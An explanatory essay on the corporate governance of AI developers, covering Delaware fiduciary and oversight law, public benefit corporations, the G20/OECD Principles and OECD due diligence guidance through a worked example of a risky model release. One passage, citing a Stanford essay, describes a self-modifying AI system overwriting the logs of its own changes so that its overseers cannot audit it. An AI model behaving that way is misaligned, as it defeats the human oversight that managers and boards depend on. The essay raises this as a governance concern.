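# Corporate governance reform for responsible AI development: the G20/OECD Principles and the governance of AI companies

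## How companies are governed and what AI development adds

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who controls a company, whose interests its directors must serve and who can stop a decision. These rules are found in statutes, court rulings, a company's founding documents and international standards such as the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance. They matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models (AI developers) largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. The rules determine who inside the company makes that decision and who can overrule it.

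Much of the relevant law comes from the US state of Delaware. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are also incorporated in Delaware.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders fund a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets the company's direction and oversees its managers. Boards have wide power over managers. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, upheld a board's decision to suspend and then dismiss a long-serving and successful chief executive. According to a case note on Mondaq, the ruling means that directors may act on credible risks before harm occurs. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's board can act before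 an accident if it distrusts its chief executive's judgment on safety.

Shareholders' power over the board is weaker in practice than on paper. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021), the first broad survey of the subject, lists what unhappy shareholders can do: complain to managers, vote for resolutions (which rarely bind the company), replace the directors, sell their shares or sue. Replacing directors is the strongest of these options, but it is expensive and rare. In 2019, activist investors launched 205 campaigns at companies of all kinds and won only 76 board seats.

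At some companies, outside shareholders cannot win a vote at all because the company has dual-class shares. These are two or more kinds of share with unequal votes, which let a small group control a company it mostly does not own. If founders hold shares with ten votes each and everyone else holds shares with one, the founders need just over 9% of the stock for a majority of the votes. Courts sometimes intervene when founders try to entrench themselves. In October 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery barred the internet company Cloudflare from going ahead with a share plan meant to preserve its two co-founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the board committee behind the plan acted to appease the founders.

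That committee was supposed to provide independent judgment. An independent director is a board member with no management role and no significant financial tie to the company or its controllers. Boards give these directors the decisions in which managers or founders have a personal stake. Independence removes one kind of bias, but it doesn't give directors knowledge of the business, which they get mostly from the managers they are supposed to check.

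### What directors owe, and to whom

Every director has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it serves. Care means informing oneself before deciding, and loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company's interests ahead of one's own. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not second-guess a decision that met both standards, even if it turned out terribly.

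Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximize its long-term value for shareholders. They may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end", according to case law quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). The focus on long-term value gives a cautious board plenty of room to turn down a profitable product on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation or bring lawsuits. But this justification depends on the company's own losses, which may be only a small part of the total losses from an AI disaster.

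### Why AI developers are a hard case

Take an invented example. An AI developer worth $500 billion can release a model that will earn it $10 billion. The release carries a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, since the law does not make them pay its debts out of their own pockets. In billions of dollars, the expected results are:

- Shareholders: 10 − (1% × 500) = a gain of 5
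- Society as a whole, shareholders included: 10 − (1% × 2,000) = a loss of 10

A board that faithfully serves its shareholders releases the model, as it would at any probability of disaster below 2%, even though society loses on average at any probability above 0.5%. Shareholders' losses stop growing once harm exceeds $500 billion, so they lose the same amount whether the total is $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

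Some of the factors the example leaves out favor release. It counts only the developer's earnings as a benefit. If users gained a further $10 billion in value beyond what they paid, society would break even. The example also assumes that shareholders own nothing else. A universal owner, an investor so widely diversified that harm to other companies reduces its own returns, would bear some of the remaining $1.5 trillion. Still, the gap between the two thresholds fairly illustrates the problem that McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, describe as one giant negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

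Many industries harm outsiders, and governments usually respond with regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that regulation will be enough for AI, because regulators know less than the companies, developers can move across borders, and governments in an arms race may want the dangerous capabilities themselves.

Nobody outside the company can check the 1% in the example either, because the developer holds the tests, the training records and the reports of odd behavior. If its managers told the board that the risk was 0.2%, the same release would have an expected gain to society of $6 billion, and even a conscientious director would approve it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on AI systems that modify their own code or training, points out that boards depend on managers to conduct technical audits and report the results. If a self-modifying system also overwrites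 the logs of its changes, the managers have no record to audit and cannot inform the board.

A developer that holds its model back gives up the $10 billion, and a competitor may still release something just as dangerous a month later. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect the less cautious company to find it easier to raise money for computing power and to hire engineers, including those who worry about safety but want to work at the frontier. Each board can therefore believe, with some justification, that its own restraint would achieve little. Changing the governance of a single company would not solve this problem, though a change imposed on all of them might.

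### The oversight duty

Delaware law requires directors to set up and monitor a system for reporting serious risks. This oversight duty is part of their fiduciary duty and dates from a 1996 Court of Chancery ruling, *Caremark*. The Delaware Supreme Court settled its form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which holds directors liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings, or "red flags". In either case, the shareholder who sues must show bad faith, and even gross carelessness is not enough. Chancellor William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

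For two decades, courts nearly always dismissed these suits at an early stage. That changed in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholder's claim that the company's board had no system for overseeing food safety. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that courts have since looked harder at risks that are critical to a company's business. A food company's board must hear about contamination, for example, and an aircraft maker's board about safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX. According to JD Supra, the court relied on the alleged lack of any board-level reporting on airplane safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty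 to senior managers within their own areas, which at an AI developer would presumably include the head of research. Bloomberg Law reports that the drug distributor Cencora settled one such case, over suspicious opioid shipments, for $111 million, and that Meta settled another, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, for $190 million.

In August 2026 the court took a narrower view of directors' liability and dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Boeing's safety oversight. A door plug had blown off a Boeing plane in flight in January 2024 because workers had removed four bolts and never put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and regulators then found 97 alleged breaches of their rules. The shareholders listed dozens of warnings that the board had received. But by then the board had a safety committee of independent directors with engineering and aviation expertise, and it discussed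 safety at every meeting. The court reasoned that regular reports of continuing problems could simply mean that the reporting system worked: "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is." In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast this with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank, in which the court was willing to infer bad faith after directors took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they looked for ways to replace the revenue.

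A full trial might have made the standard clearer. The first trial on an oversight claim, in the Blue Bell case, ended in late March 2026. Testimony about the company's reporting system "raised the court's eyebrows," but Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still rated a win for the directors as highly probable.

These rules give an AI developer's directors a good reason to demand regular reports on dangerous capabilities, since directors are most likely to lose a suit if they have no reporting system at all. But the rules might not prevent the release in the example. A board that receives a report of a 1% chance of disaster, discusses it and goes ahead has probably done its duty. Boeing's directors escaped liability even though their efforts had not brought much improvement. These suits are also usually derivative, meaning that shareholders bring them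 on the company's behalf. Any damages compensate the company for its own losses, and the people whom the model harmed receive nothing from them.

Courts have also not settled whether AI safety counts as a critical risk in the *Marchand* sense. The Stanford essay considers it plausible for a company whose core product depends on self-improving AI. It also cites the *SolarWinds* case as a caution. Shareholders sued after hackers used the company's software updates to break into thousands of customers' networks, but the courts dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk where there was no bad faith or breach of law. A statute that sets safety rules for AI developers would strengthen the oversight duty indirectly, because directors may take business risks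 but may not knowingly let the company break the law.

### Public benefit corporations

Another approach changes whom the directors serve. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. Delaware first allowed the form in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit, but it does not specify how much weight to give each.

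In the example, the directors of a PBC may therefore count the whole $2 trillion and withhold the model, without having to claim that caution will eventually benefit shareholders. The code is much less effective at compelling them to act this way.

The people who would suffer the harm cannot sue, because the code states that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock. If the same company went public, $2 million would be enough, so many more shareholders could sue.

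Directors have a strong defense even against a plaintiff who qualifies to sue. They satisfy their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, so a director whose shares would rise sharply in value after a release can still count as disinterested. The code requires the company to report on the public benefit, with objectives, standards and an assessment of success. However, the company has to give this report only to shareholders, and only every two years, unless its own documents require more.

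A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a student lender and a PBC, was running short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing investors that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Because control was changing hands, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have had to seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that this rule does not bind a PBC's board, which must balance all three interests even when control changes hands. An AI developer organized as a PBC could presumably rely on the ruling to choose a more careful buyer over the highest bidder.

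The court nevertheless applied the statutory defense and dismissed the case. The shareholders had challenged only the committee's search for better offers, which concerned their own money, and not its balancing of the other interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. That protection covers a board that puts safety first, and it seems to cover equally well a board that weighs safety briefly and chooses revenue.

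PBC status is also not permanent. In 2017 the code had a section that set special votes for certain amendments and mergers, as the contents list in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows, but the current code has no such section. A PBC can now drop its public purpose the same way it would change most other parts of its certificate, with a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares, unless the certificate requires a larger vote.

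Before the *Drakes Landing* ruling, McDonnell and Rozenshtein had concluded that a company can claim to serve the public as a pretext for pursuing profit, and that its legal form will do little to stop it. The ruling gives little reason to revise that conclusion. They saw more promise in arrangements that change who chooses the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried one, using a mission guardian, which is a nonprofit or trust that is separate from the ordinary shareholders and has legal power to protect the company's stated purpose.

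### Levers beyond the boardroom

People other than boards and shareholders also influence a company. Cihon, Schuett and Baum sort the possible actors into nine types and give cases for each, mostly from 2018 to 2020.

| Actor | Main levers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Policies, review processes, ethics committees | OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019; Google disbanded an outside advisory council soon after launching it |
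| Workers | Internal objections, leaks, open letters, walkouts | Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-video project, after more than 3,000 employees protested; Amazon ignored a similar letter about facial recognition |
| Investors | Votes, board seats, selling shares, lawsuits | Two shareholder resolutions on Amazon's facial recognition failed |
| Partners and competitors | Contract terms, insurance conditions, example | IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020; Amazon and Microsoft soon did the same |
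| Industry consortia | Shared practices and standards | The Partnership on AI advised Salesforce on releasing a language model |
| Campaigners and other nonprofits | Research, advocacy | The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sales in 2018, at first without success |
| The public | Buying choices, votes, protest | Protests against police brutality preceded the 2020 decisions on facial recognition |
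| The press | Investigation, publicity | Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven |
| Governments | Rules, taxes, purchasing, fines | Facebook paid $5 billion in a 2019 privacy settlement, against a profit of nearly $18.5 billion that year |

Most of the successes required several groups to act. Once someone had leaked the Maven contract and the press had published it, employees could sign a letter about it. Workers acting alone were less successful. About 6,000 Amazon employees, backed by a shareholder resolution, asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, but it continued. The survey attributes workers' influence to a shortage of AI talent and predicts that this influence will fade if the shortage eases.

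Nearly all these disputes were about a product or a contract that outsiders could see and understand. Cihon and colleagues observe that the press and the public pay much more attention to AI systems already in use than to research and early development. But an AI developer may make some of its most dangerous decisions early, such as what to train and what to let a model do inside the company before anyone outside knows it exists. The press and campaigners can't respond to those decisions unless a whistleblower reveals them. Managers can act at that stage, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), in its summary of *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, describes them as often especially influential. Neither the paper nor the summary measures how well any method of influence works, and Cihon and colleagues describe their cases as partly a convenience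 sample.

Ownership among leading AI developers has changed since the survey appeared. The survey focused on Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, all listed companies, and noted that the founders of Alphabet and Facebook held enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal. By 2024 McDonnell and Rozenshtein were writing about OpenAI and Anthropic as leading developers. Both were privately held and were raising very large sums from investors who could not elect a majority of the board. OpenAI then reorganized its business as a PBC in 2025, with its nonprofit still in control. Investors who want these two companies to be more cautious face an obstacle similar to the one at Alphabet and Facebook, but the deciding power over who sits on the board now belongs to a mission guardian instead of the founders.

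## The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance applied to AI developers

Delaware law covers only companies incorporated in Delaware. The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, a set of recommendations that governments use to judge and improve their own rules, are the closest thing to a worldwide standard. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, first published them in 1999, and they have since become the international benchmark, according to Agence Europe's *G20 and OECD review their corporate governance principles*. The OECD revised them in 2004, 2015 and 2023, and the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, endorsed the last two versions.

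The current G20/OECD Principles are set out in the appendix to the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023). They include a new chapter prompted largely by climate change but contain almost nothing about AI. Their provisions on boards, pay, disclosure and whistleblowing still apply to a listed AI developer as they would to any other listed company.

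### Legal status and influence

The Principles are not binding, and the OECD recommends only that governments "take due account" of them. They are meant mainly for policy makers and deal mainly with publicly traded companies. For other companies they "may also be a useful tool", so an AI developer that stays private is at the edge of their scope, however large it grows.

Before a provision applies to a company, a government, regulator or stock exchange must write it into a statute, a listing rule or a national corporate governance code. Codes often require companies to "comply or explain", which means following each recommendation or publishing a reason for not doing so. Shareholders then decide whether the reason is good enough. If founders control the votes, other shareholders who reject the reason can do little except sell their shares.

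International bodies add some pressure. The World Bank assesses countries' corporate governance against the Principles, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, counts them among its key standards. The OECD publishes a Corporate Governance Factbook every two years that tracks what countries have done. The latest edition (OECD, 2025) compares the rules of 52 jurisdictions and covers provisions enacted through the end of 2024. None of this can compel a change in the law, so Delaware's legislature does not have to amend its corporate code even though the United States belongs to the OECD.

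### The six chapters

Each chapter opens with one general principle. Numbered principles follow, with annotations that explain them and give examples.

| Chapter | Subject | Provisions most relevant to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| I | The legal and regulatory framework | No gaps between regulators (I.C); digital technology (I.F) |
| II | Shareholders' rights | Electing and removing directors (II.A); proposing resolutions (II.C.4); classes of shares (II.E); controlling shareholders (II.G) |
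| III | Institutional investors and stock markets | Published voting policies (III.A) |
| IV | Disclosure | Control arrangements (IV.A.3); major owners and voting rights (IV.A.4); foreseeable risks (IV.A.8) |
| V | The board | Directors' duties (V.A); risk oversight (V.D.2); pay (V.D.5); conflicts of interest and whistleblowing (V.D.7); independence and committees (V.E); information (V.F) |
| VI | Sustainability and resilience | Materiality (VI.A.1); public benefit companies (VI.B.1); workers' concerns (VI.D.5) |

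The G20/OECD Principles use the term "artificial intelligence" once, in the annotation to Principle I.F, which is about regulators that use AI to supervise companies. The annotation says these regulators should keep a human involved, because algorithms can carry over existing biases and staff can rely on them too much. It adds that most regulators prefer technology-neutral rules that do not discourage innovation. Principle I.F does not address companies that build AI. Principle I.C may matter more to them, because its annotation warns governments against leaving an issue unaddressed when no authority is explicitly responsible for it, which could easily happen with the release of a dangerous model.

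Under Chapter III, investors such as pension funds should publish how they intend to vote. The annotation to III.A also encourages them to talk to companies about risks to their whole portfolio that they cannot avoid by diversifying. Several investors have written their own guidelines for AI.

Chapter VI was the main addition to the Principles in 2023. The OECD explains in a foreword that the chapter responds to climate-related and other sustainability risks and absorbed an older chapter on stakeholders. In the Principles, stakeholders are people other than shareholders who have an interest in the company: its workforce, creditors, customers, suppliers and "affected communities". The harm from an AI disaster would fall mostly on affected communities.

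### Unequal votes and controlling shareholders

Dual-class shares are compatible with the Principles. Principle II.E requires equal treatment only within a class of shares, so founders' shares may carry more votes than the public's, as long as buyers can learn the difference before they invest. The annotation leaves the choice of capital structure to managers and the board, subject to shareholders' approval, and states that shares with few or no votes can be an efficient way to raise money. If a company later changes the voting rights, the classes harmed by the change should have to approve it.

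The Principles' main safeguard is that a company should disclose any arrangement that gives someone more control than their share of the equity would (IV.A.3 and IV.A.4). These arrangements include special voting rights, holding companies and agreements among shareholders to vote together. The Principles do not limit how unequal the votes may be or set a date by which the extra votes must expire.

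The annotation to II.G warns that the potential for abuse is "marked" when controlling shareholders have more control than their risk as owners justifies. The remedies it lists include a clear duty of loyalty to all shareholders, larger majorities for certain decisions and voting methods that help minorities elect a director.

But these remedies protect shareholders from abuse by other shareholders, such as inflated pay for relatives, transactions that favor the controller and "systematic bias in business decisions". A founder who pushes through a dangerous release that raises the value of every share has cheated no shareholder. Shareholders would have more grounds to complain if the founder held back a profitable model for safety, since they could say that personal convictions had biased the decision. Unequal voting rights can therefore make a company more or less cautious, depending on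 who holds the extra votes, and the Principles offer no way to tell the two cases apart.

The Principles also fit awkwardly with mission guardians. Under II.A, electing and removing directors is a basic shareholder right. A guardian could presumably hold a special class of share under II.E if the company disclosed that class in advance. However, V.B requires directors to treat all shareholders even-handedly, whoever elected them, so a director chosen by a guardian could not act simply as its delegate.

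VI.B.1, on public benefit companies, has a similar slant. It calls for the law to protect shareholders who object when an existing company adds a public purpose, for example by requiring a supermajority or letting them sell their shares back at a fair price. The Principles have no matching protection for the public when a company drops its purpose, which a Delaware public benefit corporation can now do by an ordinary majority vote.

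### A dangerous model comes before the board

The World Economic Forum applied the 2015 edition of the Principles to AI in a toolkit for company boards. Directors are meant to review, among other things, how well managers anticipate the effects of the company's AI plans on society. The toolkit is mostly about companies that use AI in their business, but a company that builds dangerous models faces harder decisions.

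Suppose the $500 billion developer from the earlier example is now a listed company whose founders hold a majority of the votes. Based on its own tests, the company rates a new model as dangerous. The safety staff put the chance of a $2 trillion disaster at 1%, but the chief executive wants to release the model and earn the $10 billion.

Under V.D.2, the board should decide in advance how much risk the company will accept. The annotation covers the risks a company "creates through its operations and relationships" as well as those that threaten it, and this is probably the most useful phrase in the Principles for AI safety. But it sets no limit on those risks, so a board that had formally accepted a 1% chance of disaster would have complied. The annotation's examples are also mostly things that happen to a company, such as health crises, supply chain disruptions and cyberattacks, rather than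 harms an AI developer might cause, which could include a health crisis. The Principles do say that boards should consider scenarios with "low probability but high impact", but only in VI.C.2, which concerns whether the company has enough capital to survive them.

The directors also need to know whether the 1% is right. V.F entitles them to accurate, relevant and timely information. According to the annotation, directors from outside management do their job better if they can speak to the head of risk management and the internal auditor and hire independent experts at the company's expense. If the chief executive told them the true figure was 0.2%, they could commission their own tests. This is the best remedy in the Principles for the directors' dependence on managers, but it works only if the directors use it. No provision requires an outside check of safety tests, and the annual external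 audit under IV.C covers the financial statements.

The Principles give some protection to an engineer who thinks managers are understating a model's danger. Under VI.D.5, workers should be able to raise concerns about "illegal or unethical practices" with the board or the authorities without suffering for it. The annotation recommends confidential access to an independent board member, often on the audit or ethics committee, and V.D.7 makes the board responsible for overseeing the whistleblowing policy. The protection is weak because it covers only "illegal or unethical" practices. An engineer could argue that releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing disaster is unethical, but managers could reply that this is a disagreement about risk. It is harder still to go to the authorities, which the annotation encourages when the complaint concerns a breach of the law and the company has failed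 to act or might retaliate. If no law forbids the release, the engineer has no breach to report, although some newer whistleblower statutes cover dangers as well as offenses.

Principle V.E requires the board to exercise objective, independent judgment, which means it needs enough directors who are independent of management. If someone is in a special position to influence the company, the annotation calls for "stringent tests" of the board's objectivity, and in some cases for directors who are also independent of the controlling shareholders. But the founders in the example could vote out any director who opposed them. The annotation addresses this only by stating that the board still owes a duty to the company and all its shareholders.

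Under V.E.2, the board should consider setting up specialized committees, in particular an audit committee and, depending on the company's size and risks, a risk committee. According to the annotation, there is merit in keeping the two separate, because an audit committee can become overloaded and risk needs time of its own. Committees monitor and advise, while the full board normally remains responsible for decisions. A safety committee with its own power to halt a release would go beyond the Principles.

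The chief executive's pay may affect the advice the board gets. Principle V.D.5 calls for pay that serves the longer-term interests of the company and its shareholders. Pay policies can use measures such as total shareholder return and "appropriate sustainability goals", and a committee made up mostly or entirely of independent directors should handle them. The annotation also endorses clawbacks, which let a company recover pay already awarded, in cases such as fraud or restated accounts. A board could add a clause that recovers a launch bonus if a model proves more dangerous than managers had reported, but the Principles don't suggest one. Tying pay to shareholder return also gives the chief executive the same bias toward release that shareholders have.

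Principle V.A requires directors to act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders, "taking into account the interests of stakeholders". The introduction to chapter V goes slightly further and expects boards to deal fairly with affected communities. These duties appear broader than those of an ordinary Delaware director, who may consider outsiders only as a means to shareholder value, but the annotation to V.A makes the difference smaller. It asks directors to consider stakeholders when making decisions "in the interest of the company's long-term success", because satisfied workers, communities and customers are good for business. It gives no guidance on decisions that would earn shareholders $5 billion but cost society $10 billion.

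V.A.1 protects directors from lawsuits over decisions they make in good faith and with due diligence. This would cover a board that held the model back, even if that clearly hurt the company in the short term, provided the board reasonably expected the company to benefit in the long run. It would also cover a board that studied the 1% carefully and released the model anyway.

Principle IV.A.8 calls for companies to disclose reasonably foreseeable material risks, whatever the outcome of the vote. The annotation recommends tailoring this disclosure to the company, so a generic statement that AI is unpredictable would not be enough. Companies need not reveal information that could damage their competitive position, unless withholding it would mislead investors or leave them less than fully informed. The Principles make no exception for test results that could help someone misuse a model, though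 a sensible regulator would need one.

Two further provisions might apply if the developer has published a frontier safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models and what it will do when they become dangerous. VI.A.4 calls for reliable, regular figures on progress toward any sustainability goal a company has announced, and VI.C.1 calls for lobbying that is consistent with such goals. The examples in the annotations are about climate. Extending the provisions to AI safety would be reasonable, but it depends on how a country defines sustainability.

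### Does materiality leave out harm to outsiders?

The main objection to relying on these disclosure rules is that they are based on materiality, the test of whether information matters enough to investors' decisions to require disclosure. According to this objection, investors care about profits, so companies will not report harm to everyone else.

Under VI.A.1, sustainability information can count as material if it would probably change how investors value the company, whether they invest or how they vote. In the example, this test covers more than the objection suggests, because a 1% chance of losing the whole $500 billion company would matter to almost any investor. The developer should therefore disclose the risk. But the test misses the scale of the disaster. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so an investor valuing it doesn't need to know how much further the harm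 could go. The test also depends heavily on liability law, because if nobody could ever trace the harm to the developer, the shareholders would lose nothing and the risk might not be material at all.

The annotation to VI.A.1 widens the definition of materiality. A company's own impact on society can be material if it is likely to affect the company's value, for instance through existing liabilities or a future tax. Risks that matter to society but not yet to investors may also become financially material later. This reasoning suits climate change, where harm builds up over decades and governments have time to react, better than it suits an AI model that could do most of its damage in a week.

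The most promising passage concerns risks that investors cannot diversify away. It gives the example of a profitable company with high carbon emissions, where losses at other companies in an investor's portfolio may wipe out the investor's gains. The same argument applies to AI. A universal owner holds the same small fraction of every listed company. The release brings the developer's shareholders an expected $5 billion, but at a 1% chance of disaster, every $100 billion of harm to other listed companies costs those companies an expected $1 billion. If more than $500 billion of the remaining $1.5 trillion fell on them, the universal owner would be better off without the release. The full size of the disaster would then affect how the owner votes, and so would be material.

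However, the Principles only observe that "some jurisdictions" treat such information as material, and that some may require or recommend disclosing it. The same is true of matters critical to stakeholders. The objection is therefore right about the minimum the Principles recommend, but not about what they allow, since a government could follow the Principles and still require AI developers to disclose the harm they expect outsiders to suffer.

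Better disclosure would also not change who makes the decision, since in the example the founders could outvote every universal owner. The Principles seem to accept this limit. The introduction to chapter VI states that directors are not expected to resolve major societal challenges alone, and it urges governments to consider policies that make companies bear the costs they impose on others. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubted that governments could do this well enough for AI.

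### OECD standards aimed at harm itself

Other OECD standards focus on harm to people, whether or not it costs investors money. The OECD AI Principles, revised in May 2024, consist of five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations to governments. They describe the qualities AI systems should have, including safety, transparency and accountability, but not how a board should make decisions. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, updated in 2023, are recommendations from governments to companies on responsible conduct. They call for due diligence, meaning that a company should look for harm it might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business partners, and address it. They define "multinational" loosely, so they can apply to a privately held developer that the corporate governance Principles barely cover.

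The OECD (2026) brought these two standards together in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which appeared on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance has six steps: build responsible conduct into company policy, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help repair any damage.

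It deals with the release in the example more directly than the corporate governance Principles do. The OECD recommends that companies set thresholds for tolerable risk and assign responsible conduct on AI to the board. They should rank risks by likelihood and severity, where severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone. A developer facing both an unlikely catastrophe and frequent minor harms should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. It can release a model gradually as evidence about the risks comes in, or restrict what the model does and who may use it. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, it should stop both development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

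The guidance also applies earlier, when a company is planning to train a model. A company that isn't confident it can safely train a model of the planned size could train a smaller or weaker one. Under the corporate governance Principles, the board would consider a training run only as a major plan or capital expenditure (V.D.1).

A determined chief executive could still find grounds to release the model. A 1% chance of disaster is hard to call "imminent". The framework is also voluntary, and the developer sets its own thresholds and may weigh the benefits of deployment against the risks when choosing safeguards.

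Governments handle complaints under the Guidelines through National Contact Points, offices that also promote the Guidelines. According to the OECD, any individual or organization can bring a case against a company in a country where the company is based or operates. The office offers mediation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations. Because the process is consensual, it cannot force a company to withdraw a model. But outsiders can use it, whereas the Delaware PBC code does not let them sue. Since due diligence covers potential harm, a campaign group could presumably bring a case before a model is released, if it knew the release was coming.

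OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes the final guidance for failing to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. OECD Watch is a civil society network that had lobbied for stronger wording. The OECD says it wanted guidance that would not become outdated. The guidance does list some high-risk uses taken from other frameworks, beginning with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For catastrophic risk, it seems a bigger weakness that the guidance sets no fixed point at which a company must stop than that its list is not longer.

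According to the OECD, its Digital Policy Committee and Investment Committee jointly oversaw the AI guidance, while the Principles belong to the Corporate Governance Committee. The two are already linked, because the annotation to V.D.2 points boards to OECD due diligence standards for help in identifying social and environmental risks. A country could therefore write the AI guidance into its corporate governance code without waiting for an amendment to the Principles.

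The Corporate Governance Committee has also begun to look at AI. In 2026 the OECD surveyed listed companies with about 20 multiple-choice questions, open until 20 July. CGI of Canada's *OECD Survey of Listed Companies on AI and Corporate Governance* says the results will go into a report for the committee, to support discussion of how governance rules can respond to "the growing use of AI". That wording suggests a focus on companies that use AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. The survey's averages could easily obscure the answers of the few companies that train the most advanced models.

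### The 2028 report as a route to amendment

The 2023 recommendation instructs the Corporate Governance Committee to report to the OECD's governing council on whether the Principles are still relevant and how countries have implemented them. The first report is due in June 2028, five years after the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. A finding that the Principles were outdated would not change them, but it would be an obvious basis for a revision. If the 2028 report does not address AI developers, the next one might not come until 2038, although the OECD can revise the Principles sooner. Past revisions came after gaps of five, eleven and eight years.

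An amendment would follow the same path as in 2023. The committee would draft it, and members of the OECD, the G20 and the Financial Stability Board took part in the committee's last review on an equal footing. The OECD council would adopt the amendment and the G20 could endorse it, which took about three months last time. Countries would then have to update their codes and laws. A change that began with the 2028 report would be unlikely to affect a company before about 2030, which is slow given that AI changes every few months.

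The amendments could be small. The annotation to V.D.2 could list dangerous AI capabilities beside digital security. The instruction in VI.C.2 to consider unlikely but severe scenarios, which now concerns the company's own capital, could also cover the people the company might harm. Governments set a precedent in 2023 when they agreed to add a chapter largely because of climate change, a harm that companies impose on others. But under that chapter, climate risk still matters mainly for its effect on investors, and AI amendments drafted the same way would have the same limit.

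## Responsible investment guidelines and shareholder votes on AI

Investors can press companies on AI without waiting for governments to revise the G20/OECD Principles. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and fund managers own much of the stock of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and some have told boards what they expect on AI. Shareholders have voted on AI proposals at the big technology companies since 2024. The proposals have lost, often heavily, and US regulators may soon abolish the federal rule that requires companies to put them on the ballot.

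### How investors influence a company

Institutional investors practise stewardship when they use votes and dialogue to influence the companies they own. Most stewardship happens in private, when an investor writes to the board or meets its chair to explain a concern and ask for a change. Private dialogue is useful because companies can give way without admitting a mistake, but outsiders can seldom tell whether it achieved anything.

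Investors can also vote against directors, for example by opposing the chair of the committee responsible for AI risk if they think the board has neglected it. Substantial opposition to directors is uncommon. The law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that directors again received strong support in the first half of the year.

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor, rather than the board, puts to a vote at the annual meeting. In most AI proposals, investors ask the company for a report. The board can ignore the result, even if a majority supports the proposal, but directors who do so risk losing votes when they stand for re-election the following year.

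Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious. In the example of the $500 billion developer, a lender collects the same interest whether or not the release earns $10 billion, but could lose its money if a disaster ruins the company. A bank could make a loan conditional on the developer following its own frontier safety framework, though a developer with plenty of other offers would probably refuse.

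Finally, investors can sell their shares, but they then give up their votes, possibly to buyers who care less about safety, and the sale may have little effect on a company that isn't issuing new shares. Refusing to provide new capital could hurt AI developers more, because they need so much of it. Investors can also refuse to fund developers that are still private, where they have no public annual meeting and must negotiate terms before investing.

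### The Principles for Responsible Investment

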